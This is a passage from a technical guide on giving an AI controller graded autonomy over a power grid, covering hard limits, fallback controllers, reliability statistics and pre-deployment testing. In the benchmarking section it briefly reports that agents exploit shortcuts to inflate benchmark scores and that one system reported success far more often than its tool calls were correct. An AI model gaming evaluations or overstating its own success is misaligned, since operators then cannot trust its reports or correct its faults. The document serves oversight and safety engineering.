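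Assigning each task its own level of autonomy deals with most of the objection, but on a tightly coupled grid the tasks affect each other. Redispatch changes the voltage, so a controller that could act on redispatch but only advise on voltage could cause a voltage problem within seconds and then have to wait for a dispatcher to approve the remedy. An operator should check the levels as a set, and should not let a system act where it could cause problems faster than the people or other systems authorized to fix them can respond.

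The intermediate stages may be the most dangerous. At SAE's level 3, a driver may stop watching the road and then have to take control at short notice. A dispatcher who supervises a usually reliable controller is in a similar position. If people must approve every action, they may stop reading the instructions after approving hundreds of good ones. Angelidis and colleagues expect oversight to become "rubber-stamping" when an agent does not show its evidence and uncertainty, and Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a constant stream of alerts can overwhelm operators. EASA's conference paper says that placing a person in the loop "is not enough".

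These are good reasons to reject a stage that gives people a job they cannot do, but they apply to some intermediate stages more than others. An operator could have dispatchers approve only a few consequential instructions a day, with time to study each one. For a task too fast for anyone to supervise, the operator could skip supervised operation and go from shadow mode to automatic action within very narrow limits. None of the proposals compares accident rates between stages, so it is unknown whether intermediate stages are generally worse than either end of the range.

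**Success at one stage may not predict success at the next.** Angelidis and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tested whether agents that answer more questions correctly are also better at declining questions they cannot answer. On one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the solvable tasks but rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while o4-mini rejected 90%. Across three benchmarks, the correlations between the two abilities ranged from −0.25 to 0.50, and none was statistically significant. Each comparison covered only eight to eleven models, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Newer models have also overtaken those tested. Still, an operator has no basis for assuming that an accurate controller will recognise when its readings are too poor to act on.

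Supervision also distorts the record that an operator would use to justify removing it. Suppose the controller proposes 200 instructions a day and dispatchers reject two. If the grid runs well for a year, that result reflects the controller and the dispatchers together. The roughly 730 rejected instructions are the best evidence of what the controller would have done alone, and engineers should simulate the consequences of each one. They should also check the approved instructions, because some may be mistakes that the dispatchers missed or that happened to do no harm.

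The protocol in *Trust Before Autonomy* answers part of this objection by measuring something different at each stage and by allowing demotion. It cannot remove the problem, because the system's first day of acting without approval is always a new situation. Operators can limit the risk by keeping each increase in autonomy small enough that they could tolerate the consequences of misjudging it.

The example controller would therefore start in shadow mode for both kinds of instruction. Dispatchers could then approve its redispatch instructions before they take effect, and later the controller could act directly on small changes that dispatchers have time to reverse. Conventional automatic equipment would continue to handle urgent voltage control, and the controller would remain in shadow mode for that task until the operator could show that the controller's worst permitted instruction would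 not start a cascade.

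## Limiting what a single error can do

The harm that a controller's worst instruction can do depends on both the model and the limits placed on it. Assessors have to judge the two together, because a weaker model with tight limits can be safer than a better one with wide powers.

Suppose two controllers each issue 200 instructions a day, or 73,000 a year. Controller A is 99% accurate and can make only small changes that dispatchers have time to reverse. If each of its 730 errors costs $1,000, the total is $730,000 a year. Controller B is 99.9% accurate but can also disconnect lines. It makes only 73 errors a year, but if one in a thousand of them causes a $1 billion blackout, its expected loss is $73 million a year, a hundred times that of A.

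Software that is separate from the model, and keeps working when the model fails, has to enforce the limits. The drawback is that a controller that can make only small changes will leave large overloads to dispatchers.

### From the model's output to the grid

Suppose the example controller proposes to lower output by 20 MW at one power station and raise it by 20 MW at another. The limiting software first checks that both stations and this type of change are on a *permitted action list*. It refuses any action not on the list. A list of forbidden actions would be weaker, because someone would have to think of every harmful action in advance.

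A size cap limits how large each instruction can be, and a rate cap limits how many the controller can send in a given time. Both work even when the grid's measurements are wrong, because the software that enforces them only has to read and count the instructions.

The software then uses a physical model of the grid to calculate how power would flow after the change. It rejects the instruction if any line would exceed its limit or the grid would no longer meet the N−1 rule. This check can catch a small but badly placed change that the caps would let through. However, it depends on measurements, so engineers should give it data separate from the controller's where they can.

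A controller can also make a series of choices that each pass these checks but together bring the grid close to trouble. In the 1990s, control engineers developed the *Simplex design* for complex controllers that they could not fully verify. It pairs the complex controller with a much simpler one that they can verify. A monitor switches to the simple controller while the system is still in a *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can bring it back to safety.

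On a grid, the simple controller might be a fixed rule that lowers output at the power station feeding an overloaded line. If the rule needs six minutes to relieve an overload and the line would disconnect after 20, the monitor has to switch to it within the first 14 minutes. Engineers need to verify only the rule and the monitor, which makes the design attractive for learned models. The recoverable region is hard to work out on a large grid because it changes with demand, weather and equipment outages.

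An *automatic stop* withdraws the controller's permission to act when a preset condition is met, such as its readings being more than a minute old. The operator also needs a tested way to undo actions. Software can record each power station's previous output and restore it, but the grid may have changed since then, so a reversal should pass the same checks as a new instruction.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

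On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order-routing software, which did not use AI. The US securities regulator, the SEC, describes what happened in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight was updating SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code reused a software flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, but did not retest the function.

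Staff installed the new code in stages from 27 July 2012. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working count of the shares already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and had sold about $3.15 billion of other stocks that it did not own.

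Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

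Knight had limits, but they were in the wrong places. It checked customers' orders before they reached SMARS, but did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Its price cap did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened. Its $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up was not connected to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that did not show the limit.

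On average, the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. An automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second, although orders already on their way would have added to the total. A person who stopped the problem within a minute would still have let almost $150 million build up.

Comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones would have been better still, because it would have detected the fault itself. The account held positions from several sources, so a stop based only on the account's size might sometimes have interrupted legitimate trading.

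### What trading rules require

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010 to prevent this kind of accident. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, fall outside price or size limits, or appear to be duplicates. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these safeguards, according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The broker must also review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

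Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. According to the SEC, their assessment largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. An assessor of a grid controller could make the same mistake by starting with the limits the vendor has built. A safer approach is to start with the ways the controller could fail and look for a limit that would contain each failure.

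Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

The European Commission's 2016 standard for algorithmic trading is more specific about the safeguards a firm must have. The table summarises the main ones and adds equivalents for a grid.

| EU requirement | What the trading firm must do | Equivalent for a grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled deployment | Before launch, limit the algorithm's range of securities, orders, positions and trading venues | Start with a few listed power stations |
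| Pre-trade controls | Block orders outside set prices, values or volumes, and cap the number of messages | Cap the size and number of instructions |
| Execution throttle | Disable a strategy after a set number of repeats, until a designated person re-enables it | Stop after several instructions in the same direction |
| Kill function | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | Cancel instructions that power stations have not yet carried out |
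| Orderly shutdown | Be able to shut the algorithm down without creating disorderly trading | Hand over to the fallback without a sudden change in output |

An execution throttle on SMARS could have contained Knight's failure even if nobody had known about Power Peg, because a throttle counts repeated actions whatever their cause. The Commission also requires firms to record who made and who approved each software change. Such a record might have exposed the missed server, but only if someone had compared it with the software installed on all eight.

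Firms do not always apply such rules well. After a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, European regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls. Most firms had them, but their practices differed and were "not always robust", according to an ESMA briefing (2026). The briefing, which is not binding, warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a major untested change, and suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model or alter a kill switch. It also says that a firm should be able to suspend an algorithm without its supplier's consent. The operator in the running example should insist on the same right.

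### Direct control of Google's data centres

Google and its AI company DeepMind faced a similar decision about autonomy when they automated data centre cooling. In 2016 they introduced a system that recommended settings for staff to check and apply. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Google's reported 40% cut in cooling energy later drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

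Staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and asked whether the system could act by itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by August 2018 the system was doing so in several data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose the best one that met its safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked the action against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

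The system also discarded low-confidence actions. If it broke a safety limit, the controls moved automatically and gradually to a neutral state. Staff could switch back to the conventional control rules at any time.

Google confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller energy savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30%, measured against performance before the AI took control. Other causes, such as changes in weather or equipment, may have contributed. Gamble and Gao did not report how often the safeguards had to act, which a grid operator would need to know more than the energy savings.

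### Learned control since 2018

A later experiment gave stronger evidence about savings and more detail about limits. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a learned controller on a university campus and in a mixed-use commercial building. For three months at each site, the controller and the existing rules generally ran on alternate days. After adjusting for outdoor temperature and cooling demand, they found energy savings of 9% and 13% at the two sites.

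The controller had to obey 59 limits on its actions, such as the range of permitted water temperatures. Software could guarantee these by refusing any other setting. Another 24 limits applied to the results, such as the temperature that the water would actually reach, and the controller could only predict whether it would meet them. It used a group of neural networks for this, and kept an action only if:

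μ + ασ ≤ u

Here μ is the networks' average prediction, σ measures how much they disagree, u is the upper limit, and α sets how cautious the controller is. Suppose the limit is 25°C, the average prediction is 24.2°C, σ is 0.5°C and α is 2. Then μ + ασ is 25.2°C, so the controller would discard the action even though the average prediction is below the limit.

This method works only if the predictions are sound. The old rules often repeated the same settings, so models trained on their records often based predictions only on the building's condition, regardless of the proposed action. Such a model could score well on past data and still be useless for choosing between actions. Networks with this flaw might make similar predictions, which would make σ small and the prediction look reliable. A grid operator should therefore not rely on the controller's forecast as its safety check.

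*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a system that first learned to imitate existing control and then had its unsafe actions corrected from outside before they took effect. That system broke temperature limits far less often than one that learned safety only through its rewards, though the imitation may explain some of the difference.

Learned control has also reached working data centres outside Google. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14% to 21% at one, where the operator first let the system run four of a room's eleven cooling units, then six, and finally all of them. Even so, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in full-scale data centres as still at an early stage, and the September 2026 review found that evidence from deployment lagged behind the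 algorithms.

These results are more relevant to redispatch than to urgent voltage control. A cooling system usually has time to return to its old rules before a room overheats, but a wrong voltage instruction in the running example causes harm in 90 seconds. The savings in Luo and colleagues' experiment were also smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment was running near capacity and the controller had fewer useful options. A grid controller may likewise help least when the grid is under most strain.

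### How limits fail

Stopping a controller can disturb the system. If the example controller stops after lowering output at one power station but before raising it at the other, the grid is left 20 MW short. The limiting software should therefore treat the two changes as a single action. Stopping also leaves earlier mistakes in place. A kill function could have cancelled Knight's unfilled orders, but the firm would still have owned the shares it had already bought. And if many systems stop under the same conditions, they can withdraw support just when others need it, as some trading systems did in the 2010 Flash Crash.

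Limits can also conflict. Luo and colleagues found that the building managers' limits sometimes left the controller with no permitted action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the system handed control back to the old rules when it could find no safe action. Some limits were so tight that the old rules broke them too, and the engineers had to revise those limits. On a grid, staff under pressure might switch off a limit that kept blocking useful work. The EU standard guards against this by allowing a firm to submit a blocked order only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has checked it and a designated person has approved it.

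The fallback may not work when someone needs it. Power Peg had sat unused for nine years while Knight changed the software around it. A simple grid controller could become outdated in the same way if engineers altered power stations or relay settings without retesting it. Dispatchers can also lose practice at work that the AI system normally does. Alternating between the learned controller and the old rules, as Luo and colleagues did to measure savings, would also keep an automatic fallback in regular use.

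### Limits for the example controller

The limits below are illustrative. They apply to the stage at which the controller can make small redispatch changes without approval.

| Limit | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Paired changes in output at 12 listed power stations | Dispatchers have time to reverse redispatch but not urgent voltage instructions |
| Size | 20 MW per instruction | One error has a small effect |
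| Rate | At least eight minutes between instructions | Dispatchers can reverse one before the next arrives |
| Running total | No more than 60 MW moved away from the schedule that dispatchers last approved | Small changes cannot keep adding up |
| Automatic stop | Readings more than a minute old, or power flows that differ from the physical model's prediction | The controller or its data may be faulty |
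| Fallback | Hold output steady, then let a simple rule return it to the schedule in 20 MW steps | The stop does not cause a sudden change |

With eight minutes between instructions, the controller can send at most eight in an hour. If all eight moved power in the same direction, they would shift 160 MW. Suppose up to 40% of any shift ends up on the most sensitive line, and that line can take another 50 MW before the grid fails the N−1 rule. One instruction would add up to 8 MW to the line, but eight could add 64 MW and exceed the limit.

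The running total prevents this. In the worst case, the controller has already moved 60 MW in one direction and then moves as far as it can in the other. That takes six instructions and shifts 120 MW, the largest redispatch possible in an hour. This shift adds 48 MW to the most sensitive line, just within the 50 MW available.

The result depends on the condition of the grid. If another line went out of service and the share rose from 40% to 60%, the same 120 MW would add 72 MW. Reducing the running total to 40 MW would bring the worst case back to 48 MW, but the outage might also leave the line with less than 50 MW of room. The operator should recalculate the limits after each change like this, or set them for the worst condition in which the controller can act.

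Dispatchers would still have to approve some instructions under these limits. Suppose half of the controller's 30 instructions an hour under strain are for redispatch. At most eight of those 15 could go ahead automatically, so at least seven would need approval. At four minutes each, checking seven would take a dispatcher 28 minutes, compared with an hour for all 15. The software counts the running total from the schedule, and each approval updates that schedule, so a dispatcher who approved instructions without reading them would let the controller move further than the calculation allows.

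The 120 MW figure depends only on whether the limiting software works, not on how accurate the controller is. Engineers can test that software by sending it thousands of bad instructions before they know how often the controller makes mistakes.

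## Working out how much evidence is enough

Limits on the size and rate of the controller's actions reduce the damage from a mistake, but the operator still needs to know how often the controller makes one. Suppose the operator wants to show that fewer than one in 100,000 of the controller's instructions is harmful, meaning that it damages equipment or cuts off customers. A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a controller that rarely gives harmful instructions can run for a long time before giving one.

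### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that an instruction is harmful, and assume it is the same for every instruction, whatever happened to the others. The probability that *n* instructions in a row are all harmless is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, the operator looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run this long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

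Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result, called the *rule of three*, gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* independent trials with no failure.

Showing that a controller issues less than one harmful instruction in 100,000 therefore takes 300,000 instructions without a harmful one. At 200 instructions a day, that is 1,500 days, or about four years. A controller that only just met this target would still issue a harmful instruction every 500 days on average. Showing that something happens less than once in a given period takes three such periods without it, so showing that the controller causes less than one regional blackout a century would take 300 years without one.

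A single harmful instruction during the test raises the requirement to about 474,000 instructions, or six and a half years. Even a controller three times better than the target, with a true rate of one harmful instruction in 300,000, would have only a 37% chance of completing 300,000 instructions without harm.

### Why four years is optimistic

The calculation treats every instruction as a separate trial. During a storm, the controller may issue 30 instructions in an hour based on the same forecast, and if the forecast is wrong, many of them may be wrong together. If instructions succeed or fail in groups of ten, the operator has to count groups instead, and 300,000 groups would take about 41 years.

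A grid also changes over four years as solar plants open, power stations close and relay settings change, so the oldest part of the record describes a somewhat different grid. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability depends on the environment it works in, and that engineers had no way to convert a result from one environment to another.

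Updates can reset the count, because a fix may introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. With monthly updates, each version would issue only about 6,000 instructions. A clean month would support a bound of one in 2,000, 50 times weaker than the target. The operator might carry over some of the earlier record if an update changed only a small, separate part of the controller.

Someone also has to notice the harm. If engineers recognise only half of the harmful instructions, the test has to be twice as long.

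Rare large losses are even harder to detect, and on a grid with heavy-tailed cascades they can account for most of the damage. Controller B in the earlier cost comparison has an expected loss of $73 million a year, yet it would have about a 75% chance of completing four years without a blackout.

### The limits for ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced this problem in aviation decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

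Finding and fixing faults does not reduce the testing needed by enough, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later fixes improve reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

They also calculated that, for someone who starts with no other knowledge of the system, any period without a failure leaves an even chance of a failure within another period of the same length. By that reasoning, after four clean years the example controller would still have a 50% chance of issuing a harmful instruction in the next four.

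Adding a second program to check the first helps less if both tend to fail on the same inputs. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 100 million runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. On a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are difficult for everyone, and programmers make similar mistakes.

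Tests can easily miss the tendency of redundant programs to fail together. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each of three versions of a program fails once in 10,000 hours, and at least two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who took that as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low. An operator who has one AI model check another therefore can't multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong.

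The target for the example controller is much less demanding than the one for aircraft. One harmful instruction in 100,000 is about one every 12,000 hours, which is difficult but possible to test. The operator cannot test the claim about one blackout a century because it has only one grid to observe, whereas airlines can collect hours from thousands of planes.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that no software has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not let assessors assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from something else.

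### What driverless cars have shown since 2016

Driverless cars provide the best test so far of how quickly an operating record can grow. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the US research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles the cars would need to drive to demonstrate their safety. One calculation uses the rule of three. Another also requires an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement in safety.

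| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release.

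The number of miles required depends heavily on how much better the cars are. Showing a 5% reduction in the death rate would take 215 billion miles, while the same formula gives about 1.1 billion for a 50% reduction. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, questioned RAND's use of a bell curve for such rare events. The approximation is reasonable for the 11-billion-mile figure, which implies about 99 deaths, but becomes unreliable when only a handful are expected.

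By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had driven more than 270 million miles without a person at the wheel. It had reached about 220 million by March, according to Quartz (2026). RAND's hypothetical fleet would have needed more than two years to drive the roughly 50 million miles Waymo added between March and June.

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had in the same five metropolitan areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. It reports 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,026. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large, though the choice of human benchmark could affect its size.

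An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion, reported in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Driverless companies report even minor bumps, but human drivers often don't, so the researchers read the description of each crash and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified, according to Carrier Management (2026).

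Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same places and years was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. This result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count, but even if they had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, its rate would still have been 37% lower.

The results behind the average vary by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. A company entering a new city could not assume that its results there would match the average.

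The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two further limits. Waymo did not use freeways during the study, and its cars often travel empty, so fewer people could be hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars still drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Empty cars affect the comparison of injuries much more than the comparison of crashes.

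There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash and injure people less often than human drivers do on the roads where Waymo operates. The evidence about deaths is still thin, because at RAND's fatality rate for human drivers, only about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles. Crash rates also leave out other kinds of failure, such as many cars stopping in the road at once.

RAND's conclusion has held up better than the mileage might suggest, because Waymo collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers in a limited number of cities, not by test-driving before release. Kalra and Paddock had recommended pilot studies with rules that change as evidence comes in. A grid operator can also expand gradually, but it can't collect as much evidence. Thousands of cars can drive at the same time, and most of their crashes harm only a few people. The example controller runs on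 one grid, and one mistake could affect everyone connected to it.

### Ways to need less testing

An operator can make a stronger claim from a shorter record by adding another kind of evidence, but each method below adds an assumption that could be wrong.

**Conservative Bayesian inference** combines the record with what engineers already believe about the system. Ordinary Bayesian methods require them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which few can do honestly. The conservative version requires only one limited statement and assumes the worst about everything left open. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) formalizes claims like these.

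Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the example controller issues fewer than one harmful instruction per million, and it then completes a clean year of 73,000 instructions. In the worst case consistent with their statement, they put the remaining 10% of their belief on a failure rate of about one in 66,000, which is high enough to matter but low enough that a clean year doesn't rule it out. The chance of a harmful instruction in the next year is then at most about 11%. If the engineers were only 50% sure, it would be at most about 35%. Someone who started with no knowledge would put it at 50%.

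The added assumption is that the engineers' confidence is justified, and a vendor's history gives limited support for it. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, someone with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successful controllers, that probability is 6/7, or about 86%, and it applies only if the new controller is similar to the others.

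**Proofs about the limiting layer** do not require predicting the AI model's behaviour. Engineers might prove that the limiting software enforces its size cap and running total for every possible model output, including those that no test has produced. Such proofs are much easier for a short program with fixed rules than for a learned model.

Littlewood and Strigini raised two problems with proofs. A proof can contain mistakes, although modern proof-checking software has made this much less of a worry. A proof also applies to a written description of the system, which may not match the real one. If a line went out of service, the proof about the example controller would still hold, but another line could then overload. So the operator is assuming that the permitted actions are safe on the real grid.

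**Severity-weighted near misses** provide information about risk even in a year without harm. The operator weights each near miss by the estimated probability that a similar event would cause serious harm. Suppose that in one year the limiting software blocks 40 instructions that would have overloaded a line, and the operator estimates from simulations that one in 1,000 such overloads would cause a blackout. The weighted total is 0.04, equivalent to one blackout every 25 years without the limits.

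Estimating accidents from near misses assumes that the engineers know the ratio between them and that the AI system doesn't change it. The second assumption may not hold, because Waymo's driverless cars cut serious crashes by more than they cut injury crashes in general. Anyone who had used the human ratio to estimate serious crashes from milder ones would have overestimated them. On a power grid, engineers could instead underestimate blackouts, because a controller that runs lines closer to their limits could have fewer near misses but more blackouts.

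**Targeted sampling** concentrates tests on the conditions where failures are most likely. The example controller issues only about 300 instructions a year under severe strain, so four years of operation would include about 1,200 of them. Even if all were harmless, the failure rate under strain could still be as high as one in 400 by the rule of three.

Engineers could instead simulate 30,000 instructions under strain. At 300 a year on the real grid, collecting that many would take 100 years. If none of the simulated instructions were harmful, the bound on the failure rate would fall to one in 10,000, or at most one harmful instruction under strain every 33 years. To estimate the overall risk, the engineers would multiply the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs.

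A grid controller suits this method because it acts slowly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a very slow system could be tested even to aviation targets in a practical amount of time if each test ran far faster than real time. They warned that slower systems usually need longer tests and that someone has to check whether each answer is correct. Targeted sampling also assumes that the simulator reproduces how the real grid fails and that the engineers have chosen the right conditions. If the greatest danger is high voltage on a quiet spring afternoon, simulating thousands of storms will not reveal it.

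### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

A further problem is that the same AI agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers compare agents on standard sets of tasks, called benchmarks, and usually report the average success rate. Angelidis and colleagues recommend a stricter measure, *pass^k*, which is the chance of success on all of *k* attempts. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. Vendors may quote the similar-looking *pass@k*, which counts success on at least one of the attempts and so makes an unreliable agent look better as *k* rises.

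Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but pass^8 averages 43% for the first and 90% for the second. An operator could use the second agent safely by excluding the tenth task from its operating envelope, but excluding tasks would not make the first agent safe.

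Published results seldom allow this comparison. In 2026, Angelidis and colleagues reviewed twelve benchmark studies of agents that analyse maps or satellite images, and only one had repeated its runs. Scores in that study varied by an average of 2.4 percentage points either way, which was more than two of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. According to Lassiter and Bent, agents also often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores, and evaluations rarely detect this.

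An agent can also finish a task without doing it correctly. On one set of 2,000 queries, a system using GPT-4o reported success on 79.7%, but its tool calls were correct on only 25.4%. On another benchmark, two rounds of reviewing and retrying its work raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct answers from 40% to 64.5%, but the share of wrong answers among those it gave barely changed, at about 29%. Newer models would probably score higher on both benchmarks, but an operator would still need to measure correctness separately from completion.

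Agents are less reliable on longer tasks because they have more opportunities to fail. Researchers summarise this with a *time horizon*, the length of task an agent can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The usual probability is 50%, which is far too low for a control room.

In a simple model, the horizon shrinks sharply as the required success rate rises. Suppose an agent completes ten-hour tasks half the time and is equally likely to fail in every minute of work. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is 0.5^(*t*/10). Its horizon is then 3.2 hours at 80% success, about nine minutes at 99%, and less than a minute at 99.9%.

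Real agents may do better than this model predicts if they correct their own mistakes, or worse if early mistakes make later steps harder. In one study that Angelidis and colleagues reviewed, agents succeeded on 100% of tasks that needed one tool but only 32% to 70% of tasks that needed ten. If the chance of failure were the same at each step, those ten-tool results would imply a one-tool success rate of only 89% to 96%, so reliability fell faster than the model predicts.

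An operator who wants to give an agent a particular task, such as preparing a switching plan, has to test it repeatedly on tasks of the same length. Angelidis and colleagues propose five runs of each benchmark task, which is enough to expose an erratic agent across a large set of tasks. But for any single task, five runs without a failure give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 45%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and below 0.1% about 3,000.

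## Testing before the system has live control

An operator can find many of a controller's faults before the controller sends any instructions to the grid. Until the controller goes live, though, a test can either use the real grid or let the controller's choices take effect, but not both. The operator therefore needs several tests, each covering some of what the others miss.

### Six tests in order

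For the example controller, the tests would run in this order:

1. **Replay.** Engineers feed the controller recorded days of grid operation and compare its instructions with what dispatchers did. This shows whether it copes with real data, including gaps, and whether its instructions are sensible one at a time.
2. **Closed-loop simulation.** The controller runs a simulated grid, where each instruction changes the readings it receives next. This shows whether a long series of its decisions keeps the grid within limits.
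3. **Tests with real control hardware.** Engineers connect the actual control computers, communication links and relays to a simulator that runs in real time. They are looking for delays, mismatched units and commands that the equipment rejects.
4. **Fault injection.** Using the same set-up, engineers break things on purpose. They might freeze a measurement, cut a link or crash the controller halfway through a paired instruction. This tests the limits and the fallback as well as the model.
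5. **Shadow mode.** The controller runs on live readings without acting, which shows how it handles the grid as it is now.
6. **A small live trial.** The controller acts within very narrow limits while dispatchers watch.

The early tests are cheap and harmless. A mismatched unit that engineers find in the third test might take a day to fix, but one that goes unnoticed until the sixth could overload a line.

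### What replay and shadow mode cannot show

In replay and shadow mode, the controller's choices do not change anything, so engineers never see what its instructions would have done to the grid or how other companies would have responded.

Suppose the example controller is in shadow mode at 17:00, and a line is carrying 92% of its 400 MW limit. The controller forecasts that demand will fall and proposes no action. The dispatcher disagrees and moves 60 MW of output from one power station to another, which takes 24 MW off the line. Demand rises, and the line peaks at 97% at 17:30.

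The records are not enough to determine whether the controller's choice would have caused an overload. Adding the 24 MW back gives a peak of 103%, which suggests the controller was wrong. But if it had been in charge, it would have detected the rising load on the line and might have acted at 17:15. In shadow mode, no action was needed then because the dispatcher had already relieved the line. The owner of a nearby battery might also have responded to a higher price by supplying power.

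Shadow mode can also hide errors that build up. If the controller tends to leave a line 1% more heavily loaded than a dispatcher would, nobody will see the error grow, because only the dispatcher's decisions are carried out. With the controller in charge, five such decisions in a row could leave the line 5% more heavily loaded.

A high rate of agreement with dispatchers is weak evidence. A controller that agreed with them on 98% of 200 daily instructions would still disagree four times a day, and engineers would learn most from those cases. They can simulate both choices from the moment of disagreement, under several assumptions about how other companies would react. If the better choice depends on the assumption, they should record the case as unresolved. Dispatchers should not see the controller's proposals during testing, because they might copy them and inflate the agreement rate.

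Closed-loop simulation does let the controller's choices take effect, but the simulated grid contains only the reactions that its builders thought to include.

### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

Most published experiments on controlling power grids with machine learning use Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE that usually advances in five-minute steps. From 2019 to 2023, RTE and its partners used it for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network.

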